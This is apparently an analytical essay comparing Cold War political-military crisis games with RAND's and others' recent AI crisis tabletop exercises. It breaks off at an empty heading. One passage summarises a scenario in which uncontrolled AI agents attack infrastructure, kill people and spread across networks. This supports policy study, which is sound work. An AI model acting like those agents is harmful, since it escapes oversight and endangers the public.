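# Cold War political-military crisis games as a baseline for AI crisis exercises

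## What crisis games are, and which games this comparison rests on

A political-military crisis game is an exercise in which people play governments in an international crisis and choose diplomatic, economic and military moves. American analysts began using these games in the mid-1950s, and officials in Washington used them into the 1980s, mostly to think through confrontations with the Soviet Union that could have ended in nuclear war. In 2025 and 2026, research institutes and several governments ran related exercises about crises over advanced artificial intelligence.

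In *Political Gaming*, a lecture to the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) traces the method to earlier games in Germany and Japan. In the early 1930s the Wehrmacht Academy began to hold yearly games that brought officers together with politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry. One game dealt with how to handle Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. Japanese planners gamed the attack on the United States in the summer of 1941, a few months before Japan carried it out.

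### Wargames, models and field exercises

Battlefield wargames mostly deal with tactical problems. Material factors such as numbers and weapons tend to settle the result, and one side wins, as measured by the ground it has taken and the losses it has inflicted. Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT who ran crisis games, thought that human factors counted for more than material ones in crisis games. Victory meant little in these games because play often stopped with the crisis unresolved, and the players came away with a judgement about a complicated situation.

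A mathematical model derives its answer from quantities and payoffs that its builder fixes beforehand. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) describes how mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica funded by the US Air Force, each built a "Cold War Game" in the same years. The mathematicians used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what an opponent chooses. They never found a usable way to include human behaviour in their tables of payoffs. In one run, the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a fictional Middle East then occupied them both. The social scientists thought the mathematicians' game still relied on human judgement, but hid it in the choice of variables. In their own version, people argued and made the decisions, and universities and the State Department adopted it.

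Some designs fall in between. Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University had people play governments, but he made the countries imaginary and gave each team set units of resources because he wanted to test theories of international relations. The Cold War games compared here used real countries.

A crisis game examines which orders a government would give, whereas a field exercise moves real troops, ships and aircraft to test whether forces can carry out their orders. The two can overlap, as in Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that used real war plans and involved military command posts around the world.

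### One turn of play

Most Cold War crisis games were free-form, meaning players could propose any plausible move and umpires judged the result without fixed rules of combat. The invented turn that follows shows the parts of such a game.

The umpires, known together as Control, hand out a scenario in which a patrol boat has seized a freighter in a disputed strait. Blue, the team that plays the United States and its allies, argues for an hour and then writes down its move, meaning its decisions for one period of game time. Blue will send two destroyers to escort the next freighter, have the ambassador offer talks, and ask a neighbouring country to open its port. Control rules that the destroyers need two days to arrive. Control also plays every actor without a team, so it refuses the port request on the neighbour's behalf.

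Red, the team that plays the adversary, learns of the destroyers and the offer, but not that half of Blue wanted to send no ships. Red decides the offer is a cover for a naval build-up, seizes a second freighter and moves bombers to a forward base. This is escalation, a rise in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. If Red had responded by blocking a road in another part of the world, the scope would have grown as well. Control then moves the clock forward, writes up the new situation and starts the next turn.

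When play ends, the organisers write an after-action report, their account of what happened and what they concluded. These could run long. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, on a Pentagon game about Vietnam in September 1966, is the third of three volumes. A fact book came out before play, a second volume held the scenarios and the teams' messages, and the third contains a commentary and a transcript of the senior players' discussion afterwards. (Control in this sense has nothing to do with the control of AI systems.)

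### The Cold War games

The comparison uses five groups of Cold War games. RAND's social scientists had played four rounds by 1956. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described these games and claimed that they could educate players, test strategies in advance, and identify problems for research. MIT adopted RAND's model. In its first large game, held at Endicott House in the autumn of 1958, senior scholars and officials played in ten teams for three days. The scenario was a coup against the Polish regime.

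The SIGMA games were the Pentagon's series on Vietnam. The Roman numeral gives a game's order within the year, so SIGMA I-64 was the first of 1964. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game played over four days that April, with three teams of about fifteen people and two moves. Players' rank varied a good deal across the series. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, players in July 1965 ranged from lieutenant colonel to major general, with civilians of similar standing. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), an event about the series, lists much more senior participants: McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force; and Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

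| Games | Date | Host | Players | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND political games | Mid-1950s | RAND's social scientists | Mostly RAND's own specialists | The Cold War at large, from Germany to Egypt |
| MIT games | 1958–72 | MIT | Senior scholars and officials; students in some games | A coup in Poland, Berlin and other crises |
| Berlin games | 1961 | US government, with Thomas Schelling as designer | Officials and advisers concerned with Berlin | Western access to Berlin |
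| SIGMA | 1962–67 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, at the Pentagon | From lieutenant colonels to the president's closest advisers | The war in Vietnam |
| Proud Prophet | 1983 | National Defense University, Washington | More than 200 people; the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in secret | War with the Soviet Union, including limited nuclear war |

These five cases were not independent of one another. MIT's games grew out of RAND's, and Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, was involved in RAND's crisis games, the Berlin games and Proud Prophet. Similar results across several of them may partly reflect their shared design.

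### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis, for present purposes, is a national-security crisis that advanced AI has caused. Three examples mark out the range.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND scenario built on a government's fear that a rival is about to pull ahead. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Nobody has attacked anyone at this point, and the crisis consists of beliefs about what a machine can do or soon will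 do. The players have to judge whether those beliefs are true.

Sabotage is another route to a crisis. Suppose the cooling fails in a data centre halfway through the training of a country's most advanced model, and engineers find altered software in the pumps. The government suspects its main rival, which denies everything. The financial damage may be small and still delay the project by months, and the government must decide how to respond to sabotage it cannot yet prove.

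An AI system may also act without authorisation from anyone. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) has players respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, that the agents are spreading through networks worldwide, and that nobody knows their motives. This case is the least like anything in the table above because no government is behind the attack, so players have none to threaten or bargain with.

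An AI crisis exercise is a game or tabletop discussion about a crisis of this sort. RAND has run more of the exercises considered here than any other organization. In its standard format, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario in the same series about an AI-designed virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, and report the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

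Other exercises have taken different forms. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day session that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Breaking Defense reported that the US Army invited technology executives to defend its networks in an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis.

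| Exercise | Host | Date | Roles | Opposing team | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | Four runs from spring 2025 | Members of the Principals Committee | None; prepared scenario | Smith and colleagues |
| Two Moonshots | RAND | Six runs, report October 2025 | Advisers to the US president | None; prepared scenario | Predd and colleagues |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | Ten runs, report April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists across the runs | None in RAND's standard format | Shenk and colleagues |
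| European exercises | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | Three sessions, report July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each, as cabinet members | None in RAND's standard format | Shamir and colleagues |
| Canadian scenarios day | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | Spring 2025 | People from government, universities and business | Facilitated breakout groups | CIGI |
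| AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 | US Army | Scenario set in 2027 | Executives of 14 technology companies, with US Cyber Command | Adversary built into the premise | Breaking Defense |

The column on opposing teams matters most for the comparison. Bloomfield held that one of the main values of a crisis game was exposing players to the hostile will of someone working from quite different assumptions. RAND writes both turns of its AI scenarios in advance, so no Red team responds to the players' decisions. Such an exercise can show what officials would want to know and which powers they would wish they had, but it gives much weaker evidence about how two governments would react to each other.

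### What a baseline is for

If officials in an AI exercise refuse to attack a rival's data centres, their restraint might come from something particular to AI, such as doubt about how far ahead the rival is, or from the ordinary caution of people who have to play a government in front of their colleagues. A baseline is an earlier set of results that helps to separate these explanations. The Cold War games can serve as one, even if they predicted nothing, because they record how people in similar roles behaved when the subject was Berlin or Vietnam. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) had a similar aim. Its organisers ran one game in many countries over two years to compare how players behaved and to see how far Cold War ideas about deterrence and escalation apply to new technology.

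The match is loose, however, because SIGMA I-66 lasted ten days and a RAND exercise on AI lasts two hours. If players behave differently in the two, the format may explain the difference as well as the technology does.

Secrecy limits the record. The government released the report on Proud Prophet only in 2012, and only in part. The surviving papers for SIGMA I-64 include the *SIGMA I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, the kind of forms archivists leave in place of documents they have withheld. A 1964 game was still news in 1985, when the *Los Angeles Times* published *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), and the CIA did not release its copy of the article until 2012. Even the debate over method was largely private. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Schelling and two colleagues argued about the value of crisis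 games in internal RAND mail in 1964. One of them, Robert Levine, reissued the exchange as a RAND paper in 1991.

The games that have become public are probably not a representative sample. The Pentagon usually held three or four senior games a year in the mid-1960s, and the Vietnam games drew attention partly because the war went badly. Journalists were less likely to report on games that produced no interesting predictions.

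The other limit is that organisers ran most of these games only once. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, repeated the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Bloomfield had suggested in 1959 that several groups play the same problem simultaneously so that organisers could compare outcomes. In 1990, Niblack and Kanter's *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* still listed the ability to change a variable and rerun a game among the requirements that traditional political-military games did not usually meet. After a single run, nobody can tell how much of the outcome came from the crisis, the particular players or one ruling by Control.

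RAND's AI exercises do better on this point. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, although the three RAND reports in the table cover only 20. Runs of the same scenario also differed. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency as they went along, and their groups of players ranged from mostly junior analysts to entirely current and former government officials.

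## How a free-form game is run, from RAND in the 1950s to AI exercises

While RAND's staff were still designing a crisis game, they argued over whether it should be repeatable. Emery recounts in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that the mathematician Robert Specht saw a trade-off between realism and repetition. A game with enough detail to resemble world politics soon overwhelmed the people running it, and nobody could run it the same way twice. A simpler game was easy to repeat but left out much of what the organisers wanted to study. RAND's mathematicians chose repetition, while its social scientists chose realism. RAND's current AI exercises keep the human discussion from the social scientists' games and drop the opposing team, which makes the exercises easy to repeat but limits what researchers can learn from them.

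### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, who guided the mathematicians' work, wanted a way to test Cold War strategies. Helmer reasoned that if one player followed a fixed American strategy and the others reacted as real countries would, the outcome would predict the strategy's results. This method required set rules and measurable quantities. Political experts could help build the model and supply its data, but Helmer wanted no intuitive judgement once play began. He likened the player to an analogue computer that receives stimuli and returns decisions.

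Play lasted two weeks. Each player represented a centre of power, and together they managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. Players could trade, form alliances, take control of countries, acquire foreign bases and fight conventional or atomic wars. They could also use underground organisations to start strikes or overthrow a government. A table set the effects of a hydrogen bomb. In one row, the target lost half of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces, and a quarter of the remaining population went into emergency service the following year. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

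The only political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action. Helmer replied that the players had bribed, threatened and subverted one another throughout, and that he had never aimed for detailed realism. His reply has some force, since a threat in his game was recognisably a political act. But the effect of a threat depended on a rule written in advance, and there had been no nuclear war on which to base that rule. The staff of the laboratory where the game took place complained instead that players could see one another's boards, so the referees could not control who knew what.

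### Goldhamer and Speier's procedure

Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, with two colleagues in RAND's social science division, assumed that history, culture and individual judgement drive politics and that nobody can put reliable numbers on them. Their game therefore depended on the players' knowledge. According to Goldhamer and Speier, every player had spent time in the country he represented and was familiar with many members of its ruling groups.

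The fourth and most ambitious round, in April 1956, had American, Soviet and Western European teams of three members each. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do. The American team could follow any strategy it considered best, even one that Congress or the voters would have blocked, because the organisers wanted to try out a wide range of American policies. RAND divided the work that later games gave to Control. Referees ruled on moves, a separate group called Nature supplied events that no government had ordered, and economists and physicists were available to answer technical questions.

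The written rules, which Emery reprints in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, set out how play went:

1. The referees chose the government that would move first. The designers thought this mattered because the first mover seized the initiative and the others had to react.
2. That team wrote down its move, with a date, and stated which other governments would learn of it. It could add its reasons and the results it expected, and the referees could insist that it did.
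3. The referees asked whether a real government could take the step within its legal and practical limits. The team could argue. If it lost, it had to amend the move or pass.
4. The referees decided what the other teams would hear. They could leak part of a secret move or pass on a false version of it.
5. Every other team then asked to move or passed. A team that wanted to pass might have to justify doing nothing.
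6. Nature moved on the same footing as the governments. It could introduce a famine, a riot, a new technology or the death of a leader.
7. The referees could take the game back to an earlier move and play it forward again with a different decision.
8. When the players agreed to stop, or the referees ended the game, everyone reviewed the moves and the strategies behind them.

Some of these rules produced better evidence than others. A team could record its expectations before it saw the result, so the reviewers could compare what the team had meant with what the other side had understood. The rule about going back partly solved Specht's problem, because it let the same people try two decisions from the same starting point. But they would know how the first attempt had turned out, so the comparison was never clean.

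Goldhamer wanted a slow game. He expected the arguments between players and referees to be among its most useful results, and he included "Nature" so that events could occur that no government had chosen. The first two rounds, early in 1955, lasted only a few days each while the designers worked out the rules. The third ran for four weeks that summer and took up about half the working time of a dozen people. In the fourth, thirteen people from RAND and the State Department worked on the game almost full time for a month. Real news kept interfering with the early rounds, so the organisers set later ones slightly in the future.

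The fourth round produced unscripted results. The Soviet team modernised its forces but made no dramatic threats, and this mild policy divided NATO more than an attack might have. European players refused to pay for new forces until someone could show that the weapons and tactics made sense. The French team exasperated the Americans by changing course so often. The allies then worked out the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, and RAND's reviewers considered this analysis one of the most useful products of the game.

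Goldhamer and Speier thought one of the greatest benefits of their games was that players felt the pressure and uncertainty under which governments make decisions. They attributed part of this to how seriously the players took their roles, so a less committed group might have learned less. Their claim that a game could test a strategy was weaker. Goldhamer had written in 1954 that he was not designing a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies. Joseph Goldsen, who assessed the fourth round, pointed out that governments measure their gains over different periods and that some apparent defeats turn out to be beneficial. The game had no score, and the people in the review judged strategies by their own opinions.

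That weakness mattered little for teaching, which is largely why the method spread. One of the State Department's players was so impressed by the game's training value that by 1958 the department was considering it for its Foreign Service Institute. Speier and Goldhamer also actively promoted the game at academic seminars, West Point and the Army War College. Hosts needed no computer or agreed model of world politics, and Bloomfield reported that one man with some part-time help could prepare a game in a couple of frantic weeks. Inside RAND, however, the social scientists remained marginal. Emery explains that the mathematicians offered answers while the social scientists raised questions, and that the mathematicians' work led to games played with computers.

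### MIT and the Pentagon

W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, took the game to MIT as a visiting professor. Lincoln Bloomfield learned of it there and directed his own version with help from Paul Kecskemeti, who had co-written RAND's rules. Bloomfield's game about a Polish crisis, held at Endicott House, needed ten teams. He expected the dispute to reach the United Nations, so groups of players had to represent Africa, Asia and Latin America.

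Bloomfield gave other organisers practical advice. He kept the subject of the game from players until it began so that the crisis would surprise them. Each team then had to write down its goals and its forecast before making a move, so that the review could compare them with what happened. In one MIT game, the staff produced a nightly newspaper with invented events and imitations of well-known columnists. If the teams sat too close together, information travelled faster than it would between real capitals. At Endicott House, players acting as foreign ministers walked from one ministry to the next and completed several negotiations in a very short time.

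He also recorded a case that shows how much power umpires have. In a game in 1958, some MIT students had French settlers and soldiers in Algeria rebel against Paris. The umpires questioned whether this was plausible, but it soon happened. Umpires are there to keep a game realistic, but they can only judge realism by their own expectations, and a crisis game is most useful when those expectations are wrong.

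Players became deeply absorbed. Emery cites a survey of 77 participants in MIT's games, about 65 per cent of whom described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense. Bloomfield compared leaving a role to waking from a vivid dream and advised organisers not to hold the whole review immediately after play.

By the time he lectured at the Army War College in November 1959, the military's advanced schools were already combining political games with military ones. The Joint War Games Agency, which ran the SIGMA series for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made crisis games routine at the Pentagon. It wrote scenarios, collected the teams' messages and issued final reports. Officials could not spare a month, as RAND's staff had, so SIGMA I-64 fitted two moves into four days. Because the games were secret, serving officers and civilians could play through a war that their own government was considering.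 The secrecy also meant that the agency that ran the games wrote the main account of them, and for years outsiders could not check its conclusions against the messages and transcripts.

### The "Day After" method

All of these games had at least two teams with opposed aims. In the early 1990s a RAND group designed a series without an opponent. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes these exercises for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse. Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to an American president. They first considered the day a crisis changed the nuclear situation, for example when a hostile state brandished a bomb, and then the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back months or years and asked which policies might have prevented the crisis or softened its effects. Each group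 wrote the president a memo at every step.

The organisers had considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another the new nuclear power. They saw that it would test people's views against an actual situation and against other players. They rejected it because each game might develop differently, and then nobody could compare the groups' strategies. Running the games would also have kept the researchers too busy to observe them.

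This was a reasonable choice because Millot and colleagues wanted to survey opinion among the people who shaped defence policy in Washington, and a survey has to put the same question to everyone. Of the 239 people who took part, 143 joined the exercise on the former Soviet Union, so at least a dozen groups must have discussed it. The researchers claimed no statistical weight for the results but believed they had found the main schools of thought. Their method is more like a group interview about a crisis than like Bloomfield's game, and RAND adopted it for its AI exercises.

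### Two hours in the Principals Committee

Smith and colleagues explain why RAND thought such exercises would suit artificial general intelligence. Its effects could be very large, but nobody knows what form they will take, so the US government will probably respond to one crisis after another rather than rely mainly on laws and policies made in advance. RAND therefore uses the exercises to identify questions that officials would need to answer in such a crisis, capabilities they would wish they had, and "playbooks", or plans for particular kinds of emergency.

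RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and asks players to assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. An expert briefs the simulated Principals Committee on intelligence reports and public news. The players question the expert. The facilitator, playing the national security adviser, leads them through their aims and a set of options that their imaginary staffs have prepared. They settle on a recommendation to the president. A second briefing describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the discussion starts again. At the end, the players reconsider their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis, as the 1990s groups did.

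Players do only light role-play. A player acting as secretary of state represents the State Department's interests but may depart from them, and need not imitate any real secretary. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare notes from different sessions to see which disagreements and requests recur.

RAND keeps sessions to two hours and requires no preparation so that it can hold many of them and busy people are more likely to come. Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of participants because nobody yet knows which kind of expertise an AGI crisis would require. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 sessions, which totaled more than 1,400 player-hours.

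RAND's later reports each cover more games than its first ones. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17. The counts cannot be added together, because the first two reports share a scenario and the third seems to overlap with the second.

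The first 52 AGI sessions involved less play than their number suggests. Thirteen people working full-time through April 1956 would have put in more than 2,000 hours, so RAND's social scientists probably spent more time on one round of their game than all the players spent on those 52 sessions. In a two-hour meeting of thirteen, each person could speak for about nine minutes even if nobody gave a briefing. That is enough time to state a position and hear the main objections, but it leaves little for the prolonged argument that Goldhamer considered the point of the exercise. Players also have less time to feel responsible for the outcome.

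| | RAND, fourth round (1956) | Endicott House (1958) | SIGMA I-64 (1964) | "Day After" (early 1990s) | "Day After AGI" (since 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Three days | Four days, two moves | Three steps | Two hours, two turns |
| Teams | Three, with opposed interests | Ten | Three | One government, with many groups | One government |
| Secrecy | Hidden moves; internal papers | Strategies revealed in the review | Classified report | No opponent; published report | No opponent; published reports |
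| Who decides what happens next | Referees and Nature | Umpires | Control | The prepared scenario | The prepared scenario |
| Repetition | Referees could replay a move | One game | One game | Same scenario for several groups | Many runs of the same scenario |

Anyone can read RAND's AI reports within months, whereas the public waited decades for the Pentagon's, and this openness is a gain. But the games themselves no longer involve concealment. In 1956 a team could misread a rival because the referees had leaked half of a secret move. In an AGI exercise, players have no opponent who could misread them, and they are uncertain only about what the briefing leaves out.

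### What one team can show

Suppose the players advise the president to sabotage a Chinese training run. In a free-form game, Control would decide how much damage the sabotage did and what Red learned of it. Red might absorb the loss, retaliate against American data centres, or treat the attack as the first move of a war. Blue would then have to deal with Red's response. In a "Day After AGI" exercise, the notetaker writes down the recommendation and the players receive a second turn written in advance, which would be the same if they had proposed talks with Beijing.

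Escalation is a sequence in which one side acts, the other interprets the act and responds, and the first side decides whether to go further. A one-team exercise contains only the first side's decisions, made in response to events the designers chose. It records the preferences of people playing one government, but it cannot show two governments driving each other into a war or pulling back from one.

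The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in which RAND asked players in American roles to respond to a Chinese AI system that was closing off US access to Chinese networks. Many of them favoured aggressive countermeasures such as sabotage. This is fair evidence that people with the players' backgrounds would propose sabotage to a president. It is much weaker evidence of how far they would go, because no Chinese team struck back and made them choose again. Players may recommend bold steps more readily when nobody in the room can retaliate.

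The designers' picture of the adversary also goes untested. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven sessions in which China exploits American anger over AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. China escalates because the scenario requires it. Designers have a reason to write an aggressive opponent, since a crisis exercise needs a crisis. They would be less likely to write the patient Soviet policy that players devised in 1956 by trying to act as Moscow would, and that caused NATO so much trouble.

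A live Red team also has weaknesses. Bloomfield doubted that Americans could react as people from a very different culture would, however well they acted, and he suggested that nationals might play their own countries. A game between two American teams shows how Americans provoke and misunderstand each other. An American Red team is still useful because it gives Blue an opponent who wants it to fail and responds to what it did. For instance, the players in Predd and colleagues' game debated whether to seek an understanding with China on AI safety or to race it. A Red team could have refused the understanding, or accepted it and cheated.

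RAND's design suits the questions RAND is asking. Officials don't need anyone to play Beijing to discover that they lack a way to check a company's claim about AGI. Using a single team also brings out disagreements inside a government, which Bloomfield thought valuable for training. The design is a problem only if readers take the recommendations as a forecast of how a crisis would unfold.

An exercise can include an opponent and still allow the comparisons that Millot and colleagues wanted. Organisers could give several Blue teams the same opening and have a live Red team respond to each, much like the simultaneous games Bloomfield proposed. This would take more staff and more than two hours, and the games would diverge after the first exchange, but the differences would show how much depends on the players. Some AI games already centre on rivalry. RAND's *Insights from the Development and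 Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI might change relations between states, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew their conclusions about AI races from 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years.

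## Gradual pressure: the SIGMA games on Vietnam and the coercion of a rival AI programme

In the first half of 1964, officials in Washington argued over how to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgencies in South Vietnam and Laos. Many favoured graduated pressure, coercion by small, increasing steps, each meant to show that worse will follow unless the target yields. In the SIGMA games, the Pentagon tested versions of this idea against a Red team that was free to refuse to yield. A government that used export controls, sanctions and sabotage to make a rival halt its AI programme would rely on much the same theory.

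### The theory in 1964

The Pentagon Papers are the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, which a former official leaked in 1971. One section, *Military Pressures Against NVN*, covers the debate over North Vietnam (NVN) from February to June 1964. The planners' basic assumption was that Hanoi would stop supporting the insurgents if it faced a credible threat to its industry. Under this theory, intact factories mattered more than destroyed ones because Hanoi could still save them.

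The first steps were covert. A committee reviewed a list of 2,062 possible operations against the North and chose the least risky for a twelve-month programme in three phases. South Vietnamese forces would carry them out with American planning, equipment and training. The first phase, from February to May, combined intelligence gathering and propaganda with about 20 acts of destruction. Later phases would include more such acts and extend them to economic targets. The committee warned that Hanoi might not give in even if everything went to plan. The Board of National Estimates, which prepared forecasts for the director of the CIA, had assessed 13 of the proposed operations and thought none would change Hanoi's policy.

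Graduated pressure depends on several conditions, and officials doubted most of them at the time. The target has to read each step as the coercer intends. A limited air strike is supposed to show that the attacker could do much more but would prefer not to. But intelligence assessments that spring warned that stronger American action would make Hanoi doubt that Washington's aims were limited. If Hanoi believed the United States meant to destroy it anyway, it would see nothing to gain by giving in.

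Gradual pressure also works only if the target cares more about the pain it expects than about what is at stake. By June, most of the president's advisers had come to think that only fairly heavy attacks were likely to have much effect on Hanoi. This view conflicted with the policy of gradual pressure, which was attractive because it could start small.

Pressure also has to grow faster than the target can adapt. A government that has weeks between attacks can repair damage, move equipment and find other suppliers, so the coercer may drop more bombs each time and still cause less additional pain.

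Finally, the target must be able to do what the coercer demands. An interagency study group reported on 1 March that American action against the North would not compel Hanoi to call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and doubted that Hanoi could do so even if it wanted to.

Officials who accepted the general idea still disagreed about how to apply it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted forceful military action soon. Planners from the State Department and the Pentagon's international security office preferred a slower approach adapted to the politics of each country. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, proposed contacting Hanoi secretly to offer economic aid, especially food, and to threaten air strikes if it refused. The United States would not publicly admit to the strikes. Under his plan, Hanoi would at least know what it had to do and what it would get in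 return. South Vietnam's government opposed stepping up the attacks because it feared the enemy would retaliate against the South.

Another part of the Pentagon Papers lists three purposes for the programme that emerged in late 1964: to show American resolve, to raise morale in Saigon and to inflict losses on the North. Planners hoped that together these would strengthen the American position enough for negotiations. But bombing could show resolve and raise morale in Saigon without changing anything in Hanoi, so officials could count a campaign as a partial success and continue it after its coercive purpose had failed.

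The covert programme had already had a similar effect. Officials recognised that it held little promise, at least in its early stages, and according to the Pentagon Papers it created a demand for more. Each new crisis in Laos or South Vietnam strengthened that demand. Graduated pressure can therefore escalate even if the target does nothing new, because people on the coercer's side treat the failure of one step as a reason to take the next.

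### Red's answer to bombing

The first SIGMA game, in February 1962, was about Laos, but play spread to Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the Red team's explanation of its strategy: "our objective was to win even though it might take years". Red thought Blue wanted only to avoid losing. If Red was right, the two sides valued the stake very differently, and time favoured Red.

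SIGMA I-64, played from 6 to 9 April 1964, tested the strategies then under discussion in Washington. The Blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. The scenario began on 15 June, after the enemy had shot down and captured an American airman, exposing how deeply the United States was already involved. Working-level officials made the moves, and more senior ones reviewed the policy conclusions.

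Blue relied on air power, and the game's main conclusion was that air power would do little to stop the insurgency. The Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day from the North. If the routes south could carry 150 tons a day, for example, bombing could stop nine-tenths of the traffic and still leave the insurgents with enough. Schneider and Ganz quote a 1964 judgement by the game's director that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" South Vietnam could then deliver and still keep up its pressure on the South.

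The report on the critique of I-64 also concluded that Blue's approach needed strong support from Congress and the public, and that it was hard to establish how far the communist powers were involved. The insurgency was within what other countries tolerated as covert warfare, but an open American attack would turn it into an ordinary war, and Washington would have to justify starting it.

Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, argued that bombing only had to discourage the North from supporting the insurgency, not destroy its ability to do so. SIGMA II-64 gave the Pentagon a chance to test this theory in September. The game was meant to examine whether bombing would reduce the North's support for the insurgents, whether it would help the South, and how it would affect joint operations by northern troops and the Viet Cong. China no longer had a team of its own. Blue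 and Red each had a senior group that set policy and an "action" group that worked out the details and briefed the seniors.

The scenario began on 12 April 1965, with American marines already in Vietnam and the Saigon government close to collapse. Blue called up part of the reserves and sent a division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, three more divisions and three air squadrons to Thailand, and two carrier groups to the region. Red avoided fighting these forces directly and worked to undermine the Saigon government and turn Thailand against the United States, while the Viet Cong shelled airfields the Americans were using. A Chinese division moved into North Vietnam, and three more went on alert.

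Blue then called up six more divisions and launched an air offensive, which Control credited with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's target list. Red strengthened its air defences and publicised the horror of the raids. In the next round Blue mined the harbour at Haiphong and bombed airfields, bridges, cement works and the North's only machine-tool plant. Troops continued to move south, and in late May of game time the enemy overran an American battalion in Laos. When play stopped, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and attacks on targets in China, and its troops faced a Chinese division in northern Laos.

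The result counted against Rostow's theory, because Blue had destroyed the industry that Hanoi was supposed to want to save and Red had not given in. Farming supported most of the North's economy, and foreign aid supplied much of the technology it needed. Once Blue had used up the target list, it could add pressure only by widening the war. The organisers concluded that bombing would stiffen the North's will to resist, and that the United States would have to declare a national emergency to raise the troops that Blue had used.

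General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted a much sharper campaign, with about sixteen days of heavy attacks on 96 important targets. He and other critics complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. The complaint is worth considering because Control decided what the bombs achieved, but in II-64 Control had been generous to Blue about physical damage. The dispute was over whether such damage would change Hanoi's mind, and LeMay needed Control to rule that it would.

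SIGMA II-65 followed in July 1965, nearly five months after sustained American bombing began. The Joint War Games Agency ran it over three moves, and senior officials then discussed a video summary. Its results contradicted the strategy of attrition favoured by General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, who hoped to wear the enemy down through losses. Attrition rests on an assumption that the planners of 1964 had also made, that the other side cannot adapt or replace its losses fast enough to stay in the fight.

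By September 1966, the games' subject had changed to how to reduce the fighting if the communists were willing to negotiate. According to Schneider and Ganz, Blue and Control still argued in SIGMA I-66 about when bombing could bring Hanoi to truce talks, and Control thought public opinion might constrain Washington more than Blue had assumed. Blue could at least offer to stop bombing in exchange for a concession. Pressure that has failed to make a target yield can still have some value in a bargain, although the coercer has sacrificed a great deal by then.

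### How strong this evidence is

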